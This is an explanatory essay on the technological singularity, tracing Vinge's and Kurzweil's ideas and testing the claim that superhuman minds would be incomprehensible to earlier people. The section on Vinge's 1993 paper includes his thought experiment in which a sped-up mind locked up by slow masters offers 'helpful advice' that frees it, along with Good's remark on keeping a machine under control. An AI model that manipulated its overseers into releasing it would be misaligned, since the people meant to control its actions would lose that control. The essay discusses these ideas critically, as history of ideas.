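# The technological singularity and the claim that major transitions cut people off from their predecessors

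## What does "singularity" mean, and what is the argument about being cut off?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point, usually the creation of intelligence greater than human, after which human affairs would change beyond what people living before it could understand. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its modern form in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized it. Most disputes about it concern whether anyone can build a machine that outthinks people, and how soon. The same writings also contain a separate claim, that some transitions leave the people before and after them unable to understand or deal with each other. Someone can expect such machines to be built and still reject this second claim. Many discussions treat the two as one idea, partly because the word "singularity" covers both.

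### A point and a boundary

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving regularly. The usual example is 1/x, which is 10 at x = 0.1, 1,000 at x = 0.001, and undefined at zero. The absolute value function, which removes a number's minus sign, also has a singularity at zero, because its slope jumps there from −1 to 1 even though the function has a value everywhere. Vinge (2005), in notes for a talk, chose this milder sense, in which some regular property disappears but nothing need become infinite. Popular accounts tend to emphasize infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to the point where a function breaks down, "usually because it's shot off toward infinity", and treats the rate of progress as that function.

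In a simple model of growth, whether progress becomes infinite at a finite date depends on one exponent. Suppose knowledge X grows at a rate of g times X to the power φ, where g is a constant. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, and X is finite at every date. If φ is 2, the solution is X = 1/(g(T − t)), which becomes infinite at the date T. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected models of both sorts in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) and remarked that few people, if any, think infinite progress plausible. An equation of the second sort may still fit real growth for a long time, until something it leaves out becomes dominant. Sandberg complained that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical, as if it all depended on a literal infinity.

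The other half of the metaphor comes from physics. In general relativity, a black hole has a singularity at its centre, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite and the equations stop giving answers. Further out is the event horizon, a boundary that nothing inside can escape, not even light, so no signal from inside reaches anyone outside. The equations still work at the horizon, and a traveller who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it.

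People confuse singularities with horizons. An article on Science 2.0, a science-blogging site, observes that the confusion over the technological singularity repeats an older one about black holes. For example, *The Singularity*, on Sandberg's website Transhuman Page, quotes a glossary that describes a black hole with gravity so intense that "no light can be shed on what lies beyond it". The quoted phrase describes a horizon. People who talk about being cut off nearly always mean the horizon, whatever they call it.

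People who compare the singularity to an event horizon seldom mention that a horizon blocks light in only one direction. Light from outside still falls in, so a traveller inside can see the stars even though no one outside can see her. If the singularity were like a horizon in this way, people after it could still know about us, while we would know nothing of the world after it.

An older usage separates prediction from understanding. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts that the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points" at which a tiny cause settles a large outcome. His examples were a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside and a spark that kindles a forest. Nobody can predict which way such things will go, but a forest fire is not mysterious once it has happened.

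### Three attempts to sort the meanings

The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of the singularity, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that people were using "the singularity" for at least three separate claims. He called them Verticality (technical change becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (minds far beyond the human level come to exist) and Unpredictability (people cannot know beforehand what the world will then be like).

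These claims don't all have to hold together. Bostrom thought that very advanced manufacturing would bring very fast progress by today's standards even without superhuman intelligence, which is something close to the first claim without the second. Sandberg describes a toy model in which human ability stays constant and machine ability rises in a straight line, so machines overtake humans without any acceleration. Maxwell's rock is an example of unpredictability without either fast progress or superhuman intelligence. The most important combination here is fast progress and superhuman intelligence without Unpredictability. Bostrom took this possibility seriously, because he was not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold. He also noticed how strong a claim it is. If it is true, people not only know little about the future but can never find out more, and anyone who really believed that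 would have no reason to try to steer the outcome.

The discussion never settled whether there has been a singularity if the machines arrive quickly but people understand them tolerably well. Bostrom rightly called this a purely verbal question. In his reply, *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues and that it would yield progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson had wanted something more precise. Lorrey (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, quotes Hanson's verdict that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Later academic usage is sometimes no more precise. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, write of an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation, a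 description broad enough to include the arrival of steam power.

Sandberg had meanwhile also sorted the meanings of "singularity" into three. In the transcension, people become something completely different and unknowable, through augmentation or by moving their minds into computers. The inflexion point is when progress is fastest, before it slows. The prediction horizon is the date after which people today can neither foresee nor understand events, which Vinge likened to an "opaque wall".

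The inflexion point is where growth is fastest. On the standard S-shaped curve, where knowledge grows towards a ceiling K, this happens when knowledge reaches K/2. It has nothing to do with anyone being cut off, and minds need not change at all. The transcension and the prediction horizon are easy to confuse because both leave people baffled. However, a transcension is a change in the beings themselves, while a prediction horizon is a limit on what particular observers can see, and it moves with the observer as an ordinary horizon does. A prediction horizon could exist without a transcension. Sandberg thought the transcension the most dangerous of his three versions because it tempts people to declare that nothing can be known and stop there, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God.

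By 2009 his list had grown to nine meanings. Only two directly concern how those before a transition relate to those after it: the prediction horizon, and a "phase transition" in which, for instance, posthumans (far more capable beings that humans make or give rise to) succeed humanity. The others concern rates of growth, feedback, the arrival of superintelligence or the instability of complex systems. In a later version of the survey, Sandberg warns that long-run data on the pace of change can probably neither support nor refute a prediction horizon. A steep rise in computing power is therefore not evidence that one group will be unable to understand another.

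Yudkowsky (2007) offers the most useful of the three classifications, because it separates a modest version of each idea from an ambitious one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, divides singularity thinkers into schools:

- **Accelerating Change.** The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which let people date future inventions with fair precision.
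- **Event Horizon.** The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind, and far weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that knowing what such a mind would do requires being at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.
- **Intelligence Explosion.** The core claim goes back to the statistician I. J. Good: minds that can improve minds close a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process races on until it hits physical limits.

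The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending today's computing trends to 2099 contradicts the strong Event Horizon view, which holds that the world by then can't be forecast. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion view, on which progress would by then be far ahead of the old curve. These last two views also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because "it will race to the physical limits" is a prediction about what superhuman minds will do.

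So a reader can accept every core claim in the list and still deny that anyone gets cut off. Of the six claims, only the strong Event Horizon claim implies that people get cut off, and it needs a separate argument.

### The argument in steps

Different writers supply different parts of the case. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Some changes add an ability that earlier minds lack.
2. Nobody can describe much of later life without using that ability.
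3. So people who lack the ability can neither predict nor understand the lives of people who have it.
4. Superhuman intelligence would be a change of this kind.
5. So people before the singularity can neither predict nor understand the world after it.

The last line contains the unknowability claim, that people before the singularity cannot understand the world after it, however hard they try. The wider cut-off claim is that a major transition (a change that adds a new way to store, pass on or use information) leaves those on either side of it unable to understand, talk to, sympathise with or live beside each other. The usual example is language, which makes the first step of the argument hard to dispute.

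The second step is plausible as long as it says "much" and not "all". A person who cannot count could not explain what a mortgage is or understand most of what happens inside a bank, but she could still see which family has to leave its house. Whether the argument works depends on how much of later life would be beyond earlier people's understanding, as the mortgage is beyond hers, and the premise does not establish that.

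The third step claims more than the second supports. It treats "much" as everything, and "lack" as "lack and cannot acquire". Someone who has never seen chess cannot follow a game, but a friend can teach her the rules in an afternoon. Ignorance implies unknowability only if no amount of explanation or study could supply the missing ability or work around it. The argument seems to depend mainly on whether that condition holds. Hanson's objection to Vinge at the symposium was essentially that humans already have general powers of abstraction, so new concepts, even those of a cleverer mind, could probably be explained to them.

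For the fourth step, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* compares the change to the gap between people and the lower animals, and calls it a point where "our old models must be discarded". But greater intelligence can mean several things. A copy of a human mind that ran a thousand times faster would outperform the original at almost any intellectual work without having any new kind of thought. Vinge grants something close to this in the 1998 exchange, where he says that speeding up minds copied into computers gives only "weak superhumanity", and that such minds would not become much greater within themselves. The argument needs a mind with some ability that people lack in the way goldfish lack grammar.

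Vinge's own short statements are often comparative. He says that progress becomes "less understandable" and that what lies beyond is "less knowable" than what came before. These claims are much easier to defend than "absolutely unpredictable", but they do not establish an absolute barrier to understanding. Evidence that later life is harder to grasp supports only the comparative claim.

### Five ways of being cut off

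Even if all five steps succeed, they concern only prediction and understanding, while the cut-off claim also covers communication, shared values and living together. Predicting later people means saying in advance what they will do. Understanding them means making sense of what they do and why, even if only afterwards. Communication means exchanging messages that both sides can use. Sharing values means caring about enough of the same things for each side to sympathise with the other's aims. Living together means occupying the same world without one side destroying or expelling the other.

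Each of these also applies in two directions, from earlier people to later ones and from later people to earlier ones. A four-year-old and her mother, a tax accountant, show how much the answers can differ within one household. The child represents the earlier people because she lacks abilities her mother has.

| | The child, facing her mother | The mother, facing her child |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Knows when she comes home and what will make her cross; has no idea what she will tell a client | Can foresee most of the day; the tantrums still surprise her |
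| Understand | Grasps why her mother is cross, and nothing of her work | Grasps nearly everything, though she cannot remember what it was like to be unable to read |
| Communicate | Yes, about food, fear, bedtime and dinosaurs | Yes, on the child's subjects; depreciation does not come up |
| Share values | Wants her mother near; does not care about solvency | Wants the child happy; disagrees about sweets |
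| Live together | Yes, and could not manage otherwise | Yes, because she chooses to |

The child, who is four, understands almost nothing of how her mother spends the working day, but she predicts the behaviour that matters to her fairly well, and the two talk constantly. The father understands the mother completely and can finish her sentences, yet they divorced because they could not stand to share a house. So neither understanding nor communication is enough for people to live together, and the child manages it with very little understanding. Her mother's goodwill keeps her safe, and that depends more on values and power than on comprehension.

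The child in this example will grow up and may become an accountant, but people before the singularity might not be able to cross over in a similar way. Whether they could depends on intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability through tools, implants or biology. If they could, being cut off would be temporary. Later people usually have an advantage because they keep the older abilities and inherit the records, but the mother's column also has a gap, since a fluent reader cannot look at a word in her own language and see only marks.

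Which of the five arise depends on how long the change takes. When it takes many generations, most people on the earlier side die before the later side takes shape. Nobody on the later side has to talk to them or live alongside them, so the only question for the later side is whether it can understand them. In a soft takeoff, the passage to superhuman intelligence takes years or longer, so both sides would share the world for a time and some people might be able to cross. In a hard takeoff, which takes hours to weeks, practically everyone from before would still be alive afterward and would have to deal with the result without having had time to learn anything.

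## What did Vinge claim, and where did the idea come from?

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to John von Neumann, a mathematician and computer pioneer who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology was advancing ever faster and changing the way people lived. These changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue as people knew it. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, though von Neumann may have been using the term loosely.

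Vinge (1993) quotes this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but thought von Neumann still had "normal progress" in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of minds greater than human, which the passage leaves out. Without such minds he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", much like the end of progress that the biologist Gunther Stent had forecast in 1969. The passage also contains nothing about anyone being unable to understand the result. Historians can explain why the medieval serf's way of life ended, so a change can end a way of life and still be understood.

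The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of greater-than-human intelligence. In a 1965 article he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

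His "unquestionably" assumes that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 110, and each later improvement is half as big as the one before. The scores then run 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, and never reach 120. These machines would still outclass people, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

Vinge complained instead that Good had captured the runaway but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences", because such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins. Good had also written that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition matters for the question of being cut off, because the machine could tell people how to control it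 only if they could understand the explanation. So the people in Good's argument fall far behind the machine in ability but still converse with it and learn from it.

The ideas that progress accelerates and that machines could surpass people are both older than Good. *The Technological Singularity* (Stephens, 2015), a thesis on the idea in fiction and politics, goes back to Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), in which people reject advanced technology for fear that machines will evolve past them. Early in the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams proposed a formula for how progress accelerates, based on how much coal a society burns, and arrived at the year 2025.

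### The story Campbell turned down

Vinge came to the subject through a problem in writing fiction. According to *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a blog essay on his novels, his first story was about a human with computer-enhanced intelligence. His younger sister persuaded him to write about an enhanced chimpanzee instead, and the magazine *Analog* published that story, "Bookworm, Run!", in 1966. When he later tried to sell the story about the human, the editor John W. Campbell sent it back with a note: "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

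Campbell's reason was that people lack the intellectual tools to understand someone of superhuman intelligence. Authors often write about characters cleverer than themselves by imitating greater speed and knowledge. An author can spend a month on a reply that her detective makes at once, and she knows from the start who committed the murder. But she can't come up with an idea that is beyond her, so she can only report that he had one, just as a novelist who can't write music can only report that the hero's symphony moved the audience.

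The blog essay then infers that people could not comprehend a society of such beings either. This doesn't necessarily follow. Historians who could not have designed an atomic bomb have written good accounts of the people who did and of what followed. Similarly, an author who cannot think a superhuman character's thoughts might still be able to describe what that character wants or what happens to the character's neighbours.

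Vinge first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. He told the story thirty years later in an interview with the podcast Geek's Guide to the Galaxy, which Wired published on 21 March 2012 as *Vernor Vinge Is Optimistic About the Collapse of Civilization* and a blog reposted the following week as *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012). On the panel he said that human-level artificial intelligence would shake the world, but that what came after superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He thought the comparison with a black hole occurred to him as he was speaking. He said the notion that people would be unable to understand the result "was probably lurking out there too", and he believed he had added only the name.

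He explained the comparison by saying that one can get only a few types of information out of a black hole. Physicists usually count three: mass, electric charge and spin. Taken literally, then, the comparison implies that outsiders can know a little about what has happened inside, and can even know it exactly.

Vinge first used the word in print in January 1983, in an opinion column in the magazine *Omni*. Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, reproduces the page, and Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists the column as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". According to *Vinge's Road to the Singularity*, he extended Campbell's point to motives in this column, so that superhuman beings would have aims as incomprehensible as their ideas. The extension is a separate claim, because someone can understand a person's motives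 without understanding their ideas, as a patient may know why a surgeon is operating without understanding the technique.

### An Earth with nobody on it

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is a detective novel based on the same idea. A few people have survived inside "bobbles", fields in which no time passes, and emerge about fifty million years from now. One of them has been murdered. The rest of humanity vanished in the twenty-third century, and the survivors argue about whether war, ecological collapse or aliens killed everyone.

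Stephens quotes one character who has another explanation. For two thousand years, he says, nearly every measure of progress had grown exponentially, and by 2200 people could raise human intelligence. He guesses that within another fifty years they could achieve any goal that can be stated objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years after that there would still be goals and striving, "but not what we could understand". He therefore calls the disappearance a Singularity rather than an extinction. By this he means "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and he thinks no human mind could grasp those models.

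The first part of the definition, that extrapolation breaks down, is also true when a pond freezes. Someone who has watched the water cool from 20 degrees to 1 will be wrong if he expects slightly colder water below zero, but he needs only a new model, which any schoolchild can learn. Vinge's event differs in the second part of the definition, that no human being could learn the new model, and the character's only argument for this is the size of the change.

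The novel does show some gradations of intelligence, however. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* describes two populations whose intelligence is slightly above human. In the early twenty-third century, one of them finds ways to distil antimatter from the sun and to build a time machine. Just two years later the other, which is a little cleverer still, finds such projects boring. An ordinary reader can easily understand both the projects and the boredom. The truly incomprehensible people have gone before the story begins, so they never appear. The survivors are cut off from these people by their absence, and never find out whether they would have understood them.

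In a 1985 afterword to the stories, Vinge predicted that the disappearance would actually happen within his readers' lifetime, according to *The Singularity*, an essay for the Long Now Foundation (Brand, 1999).

### The 1993 paper

Most later writers cite the paper Vinge gave in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He opened by saying that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

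Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that one could reasonably call the user superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly. In the 2012 interview he added a fifth possibility, that the world's embedded microprocessors might be networked until "reality itself wakes up", and he called this the most alien of the possibilities.

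Only the awake computer and the awakened microprocessors leave people out altogether. In the other cases, at least some of the superhuman beings, or parts of them, are people who lived before the singularity. Vinge called these approaches intelligence amplification and thought they were very likely easier than building a mind from scratch, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

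Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been saying for thirty years that results were thirty years away. He based his estimate mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he also described how it could be wrong. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had thought computers were ten to forty years away from matching the raw power of the brain, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally assumed. If so, the computers of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion, and hardware progress could level off before the singularity occurred. But he thought that if the singularity could happen at all, it would, because the advantage of getting there first was so great that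 a ban in one place would only let someone else do it.

As evidence that the coming change was already having an effect, Vinge pointed to his own profession. "Hard" science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their strangest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable quite soon. Even a civilisation spread across a few planets seemed to lie beyond that wall. A journalist outside the profession described the same change in Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*. Older epics, such as Isaac Asimov's Foundation books, have people much like us living thousands of years from now, but many leading writers had become unwilling to look more than twenty years ahead.

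Vinge dealt with the wall in his own space stories by changing the laws of nature. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) divides the galaxy into Zones, and the Zone a civilisation lives in limits how intelligent its minds and machines can become. He told Strange Horizons that this gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress". He thought Charles Stross was the most courageous writer, and Stross's *Accelerando* follows events from the 2010s through the 2070s. But Vinge recalled Stross saying that by the 2070s he was no longer seriously claiming to describe what such a world would be like.

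The wall is decent evidence that superhuman beings are hard to portray, but much weaker evidence that nobody can know anything about them. Novelists need a plot that readers of their own day can follow and characters those readers care about. A forecaster needs neither, and can say that energy use will rise, or that people without property will fare badly, without being able to write a scene of dialogue. The evidence is weaker still because the people who reported the wall had already accepted that such beings were coming.

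### Faster minds and deeper minds

The paper also contains Vinge's best attempt to say what kind of superiority would put a mind out of reach. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for them, and he would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge called a mind whose only advantage is speed weakly superhuman. He guessed that it would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks would be more than 57,000 years at the mind's own speed.

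Strong superhumanity would be more than a faster human mind. Vinge illustrated this by asking whether a dog whose mind was enormously sped up would ever reach a single human insight through "a thousand years of doggy living." The expected answer is no, so there must be kinds of understanding that no amount of extra time can supply.

A weakly superhuman mind, such as a sped-up copy of a human mind, has no new kind of thought, and a patient person could follow its notes line by line. Only a strongly superhuman mind could be unintelligible in the way Vinge meant. He admitted that it is hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like, but said the difference "appears to be profound".

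Vinge did describe some features of the new era. Strongly superhuman beings would communicate at many different speeds, some far beyond speech or writing. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and a single self could grow or shrink to fit the problem. He concluded that the era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds that exchange little information. Humans can follow this outline, so the future it describes is not completely opaque to us, though living in it may be unimaginable.

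In the same pages, Vinge came closest to the wider claim that major transitions cut people off from their predecessors. He supposed that all goes well and that people themselves become superhuman. A mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop", so it would have to grow. When it has become great enough and looks back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" He left the question open. But the question is about sympathy, and the later mind might understand its earlier self perfectly and still not care about it.

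### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge explains most clearly how this change differs from earlier ones with an example in *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge*. If a time machine brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century, you could explain our world to him, and he would "come up to speed in a day or two" and probably enjoy himself. If you tried the same with a goldfish, no explanation would ever mean anything to it.

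The example is deliberately about understanding rather than prediction. Twain could not have foreseen the internet, and it would astonish him, but he could follow someone who explained what it was for. He understood the new machines of his own day, and he lost a fortune investing in a typesetting device. Vinge's point was that past inventions had unexpected consequences, but people could make sense of them once they had seen them. So the telephone, the aeroplane and antibiotics were not singularities in his sense, however much they surprised everyone. He had in mind an event that the people left behind could not understand even afterwards, with a patient teacher to help them.

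The ever-accelerating progress in Ulam's passage would not qualify either, at least not on its own. If a century's worth of ordinary inventions arrived in a single year, Twain could still understand any one of them. But he needs two days to absorb the changes since his death, so if the world changed that much again every day, he would never catch up. Speed alone could therefore leave people behind, and being left behind might feel much like living among incomprehensible beings.

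Vinge's comparison with Twain depends largely on what counts as coming up to speed. After two days Twain would know what a smartphone does and why people keep looking at it. He would not know how to make one, but neither do most people who own one. Vinge judges Twain by what an ordinary person understands, and it seems fair to judge people after the singularity by the same standard. If a superhuman being could tell us roughly what it was trying to do and what its machines did for it, we would understand its world about as well as Twain would understand ours.

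The goldfish can't understand an explanation of anything, so its failure has little to do with how far our world is from its own. The example therefore doesn't show which of the two we would resemble. Vinge needed a separate reason to liken humans to the goldfish, and he found it mainly in the comparison with animal evolution, where the arrival of humans was a change of this size.

Vinge also accepted an important limit on the claim. A friend in robotics told him that he agreed with everything except the unintelligibility, since the new world is "not unintelligible if you are riding the curve of increasing intelligence", which the friend intended to do. Vinge agreed that the world after the singularity would make sense to people who had amplified their own intelligence, but said it would be unintelligible to "the likes of you and me". The barrier he had in mind therefore separates levels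 of ability, and people can get past it by raising their own ability enough.

### The restatement of 1998

After the symposium that Hanson organised in 1998, the discussion continued on the Extropians email list. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) collect 15 of the posts, including a reply of 16 September in which Vinge claimed that superhuman intelligence is plausible and that the progress it brings would be "qualitatively less understandable". Beyond these two claims, he wrote, the form of the posthuman world was "not at all specified or restricted".

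This is much milder than the novel, where the new models are simply beyond our intelligence. Vinge distinguished the two versions in his replies at the symposium. He called the mild one, that a superhuman world would be different in kind and less knowable than anything before, "still very credible". He still intuitively favoured the strong one, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it against Hanson's objections, and said that a more level-headed view had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He was nevertheless willing to speculate, and thought that if the change came slowly, working out beforehand what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death". That seems inconsistent with the strong version, which implies that nobody can find this out.

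Other contributors asked why Vinge did not call it a horizon, since a person whose intelligence grew along with the technology would never reach a point where everything became dark. Vinge agreed that such a person would see it that way, but he kept "singularity", partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person is there before and after. He wrote that a child contains everything that was in the embryo she grew from, yet it would be odd to describe her as an embryo that has moved along to better things. In 2012 he made a related point about the fertilised egg he came from. He was sure he understood the egg as well as it ever understood itself, but he doubted that it understood him very well.

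He sorted the future into three cases for planning: a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, or no singularity, which included a singularity that nobody recognises. He also ranked some scenarios by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. The first was a very hard takeoff from many small processors working together. The second was no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the idea that people and their machines are gradually forming one larger organism. The Metaman takeoff would be so gentle that a man in the audience at a 1982 conference thought it had happened centuries ago.

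In the symposium replies, Vinge expressed the runner-up as a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Every tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in computing power would produce linear growth in useful ability, with no runaway. Vinge claimed only that analysts in 2050 might look back and find something like this law obvious, not that it was true.

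Vinge also didn't think that anything would become infinite if the singularity did arrive. When Peter McCluskey, one of the symposium's commentators, raised the matter, Vinge agreed that this implication was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity".

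## What did Kurzweil change, and do his curves contain a break?

Vinge argued that superhuman minds would come first and cause runaway progress, whereas Ray Kurzweil began with the progress. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He does expect superhuman machines, but this definition doesn't require them. A hand-loom weaver in 1820 could have used the same words about the power loom. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* calls the definition vaguer than the earlier one, in which the word meant the arrival of machine superintelligence.

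### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's case rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of a technology to build the next, as when engineers design computer chips on computers, so better tools make the next improvement come sooner. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) restates the law for information technologies, which he says become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. In 2005 he also wrote that a technology attracts more money as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005.

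Kurzweil applies the law to two quantities, of which only one, the computing power that a dollar buys, is easy to measure. His graph of it starts in 1939, before the transistor existed, so the trend doesn't depend on any one kind of machine. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) said that this sort of measure was doubling about every year. According to his 2024 book, a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, whereas yearly doubling over 18 years would have multiplied it by about 260,000. The actual figure implies a doubling about every sixteen months, which is the rate Kurzweil now gives. He nevertheless writes that people have "kept on schedule for the Singularity".

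The other quantity is the rate of "paradigm shift", or how often people change their basic technical methods. Kurzweil says this rate doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The calculation gives (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years, which is reasonably close to his figure. Doubling every decade also means that each century contains 1,024 times as much progress as the one before. If the rule held in the past, the whole nineteenth century, with its railways, telegraphs and anaesthetics, contained about as much progress as five days in 2000.

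Kurzweil could reply that doubling took longer in earlier times, since he claims the ten-year figure only for "right now". But then the forecast depends on how fast the doubling time is changing, and there is no agreed unit of progress for measuring that.

### Six epochs and two dates

Kurzweil fits the law into a history of the universe in six epochs, each with its own way of storing information. Atoms store it in the first epoch, DNA in the second, brains in the third, and the hardware and software that people design in the fourth. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with technology, and the singularity begins. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth until the universe "wakes up".

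The second, third and fourth epochs each begin with a major transition. None of these transitions eliminated what came before. Brains, for example, still grow from DNA. But DNA had no understanding to lose, so we can't infer from the early epochs whether people would still understand their world after the fifth begins.

Kurzweil expects that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test by conversing in text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He first made this prediction in 1999 and later bet on it with Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much harder than the usual ones. He dates the singularity to 2045.

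The 2024 book keeps both dates and all six epochs, and says that passing the Turing test will bring people into the fifth. Some details have changed. In 2005 Kurzweil expected brain scans to give a detailed understanding of every brain region within two decades, and planned to build intelligent software from the results. In 2024 he credits recent advances in artificial intelligence to better algorithms and large collections of data.

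Kurzweil has also changed the measure he uses in his forecast for 2045. In 2005 he said that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence that existed when he wrote. In 2024 he said that people would extend their own minds "many millions-fold". The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* describes him as more confident than ever and his singularity as "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

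### Seeing past the horizon

Kurzweil also compares the singularity to a black hole, but he describes the horizon as easier to see past than Vinge did. In 2005 he wrote that he had found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond it, and that people can still make "meaningful statements" about life on the other side. He therefore rejects the unknowability claim, arguing in the question-and-answer piece that physicists have drawn conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. Physicists can do this because they have a theory of gravity that they tested elsewhere. To reason about superhuman minds in the same way, people would need a theory of minds that holds far above the human level, but Kurzweil offers mainly growth curves.

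Kurzweil sounds more cautious in 2024, writing that nobody can "say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity". He now says he chose the word "singularity" because it conveys that people cannot comprehend such a change at their present level of intelligence.

Kurzweil does make forecasts about what happens after the singularity, some of them numerical. He says that by the end of this century, the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. Yudkowsky objects that extending smooth curves past the singularity conflicts with Vinge's claim that what follows is unpredictable, and his objection applies to forecasts like this one. If superhuman minds decide what happens after 2045, they also decide how many computers to build, and no one can predict that choice from a twentieth-century curve.

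Kurzweil answers a similar complaint, that nobody can predict how a single research project will turn out. He points out that nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas either, but the laws of thermodynamics describe the whole gas very reliably. Similarly, he might be able to forecast the total power of computers in 2099 without knowing what anyone will do with them.

This is a fair defence of his forecasts up to 2045, since thousands of competing companies behave somewhat like molecules. It is weaker after that, because the gas laws depend on molecules being unable to change their behaviour in response to a prediction, and a few very capable minds might do so. The defence also leaves out most of what people want to know about the future. For example, the total electricity output of 2026 doesn't show what people were using the electricity for.

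### Merging instead of being overtaken

Kurzweil differs from Vinge mainly on who goes through the change. Vinge saw intelligence amplification as one of several routes to the singularity, and thought people might simply be overtaken. Kurzweil makes the merger of people with their machines central. In his 2024 account, he predicts that people will connect the upper layers of the cortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that the added parts will soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological ones. He grants that the change is beyond people's present understanding, but says "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". The same people would then live through the singularity, and their understanding would grow along with what they had to understand.

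This applies only to people who take part. In the question-and-answer piece, Kurzweil says that the singularity will come when progress is so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". In the 2005 book, he illustrates the position of unenhanced people with a dialogue between Molly, a woman living in 2004, and George, a machine intelligence from 2048. Molly worries that George will keep her happy and uninformed. George assures her that she will be able to understand what he is doing if she really wants to, but she would have to become enhanced first. He will be devoted to her even if she prefers to stay as she is.

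Molly can cross over whenever she likes, so in Kurzweil's version people are cut off by choice, unlike Vinge's goldfish, which could not cross over. But Kurzweil's optimism depends on the timing of two technologies. He predicts that machines will reach the human level in 2029 and that people will connect their brains to the cloud some time in the 2030s. If the machines improved quickly in between, or if the brain connections came twenty years late, everyone would be unenhanced for a while, whether or not they wanted to be.

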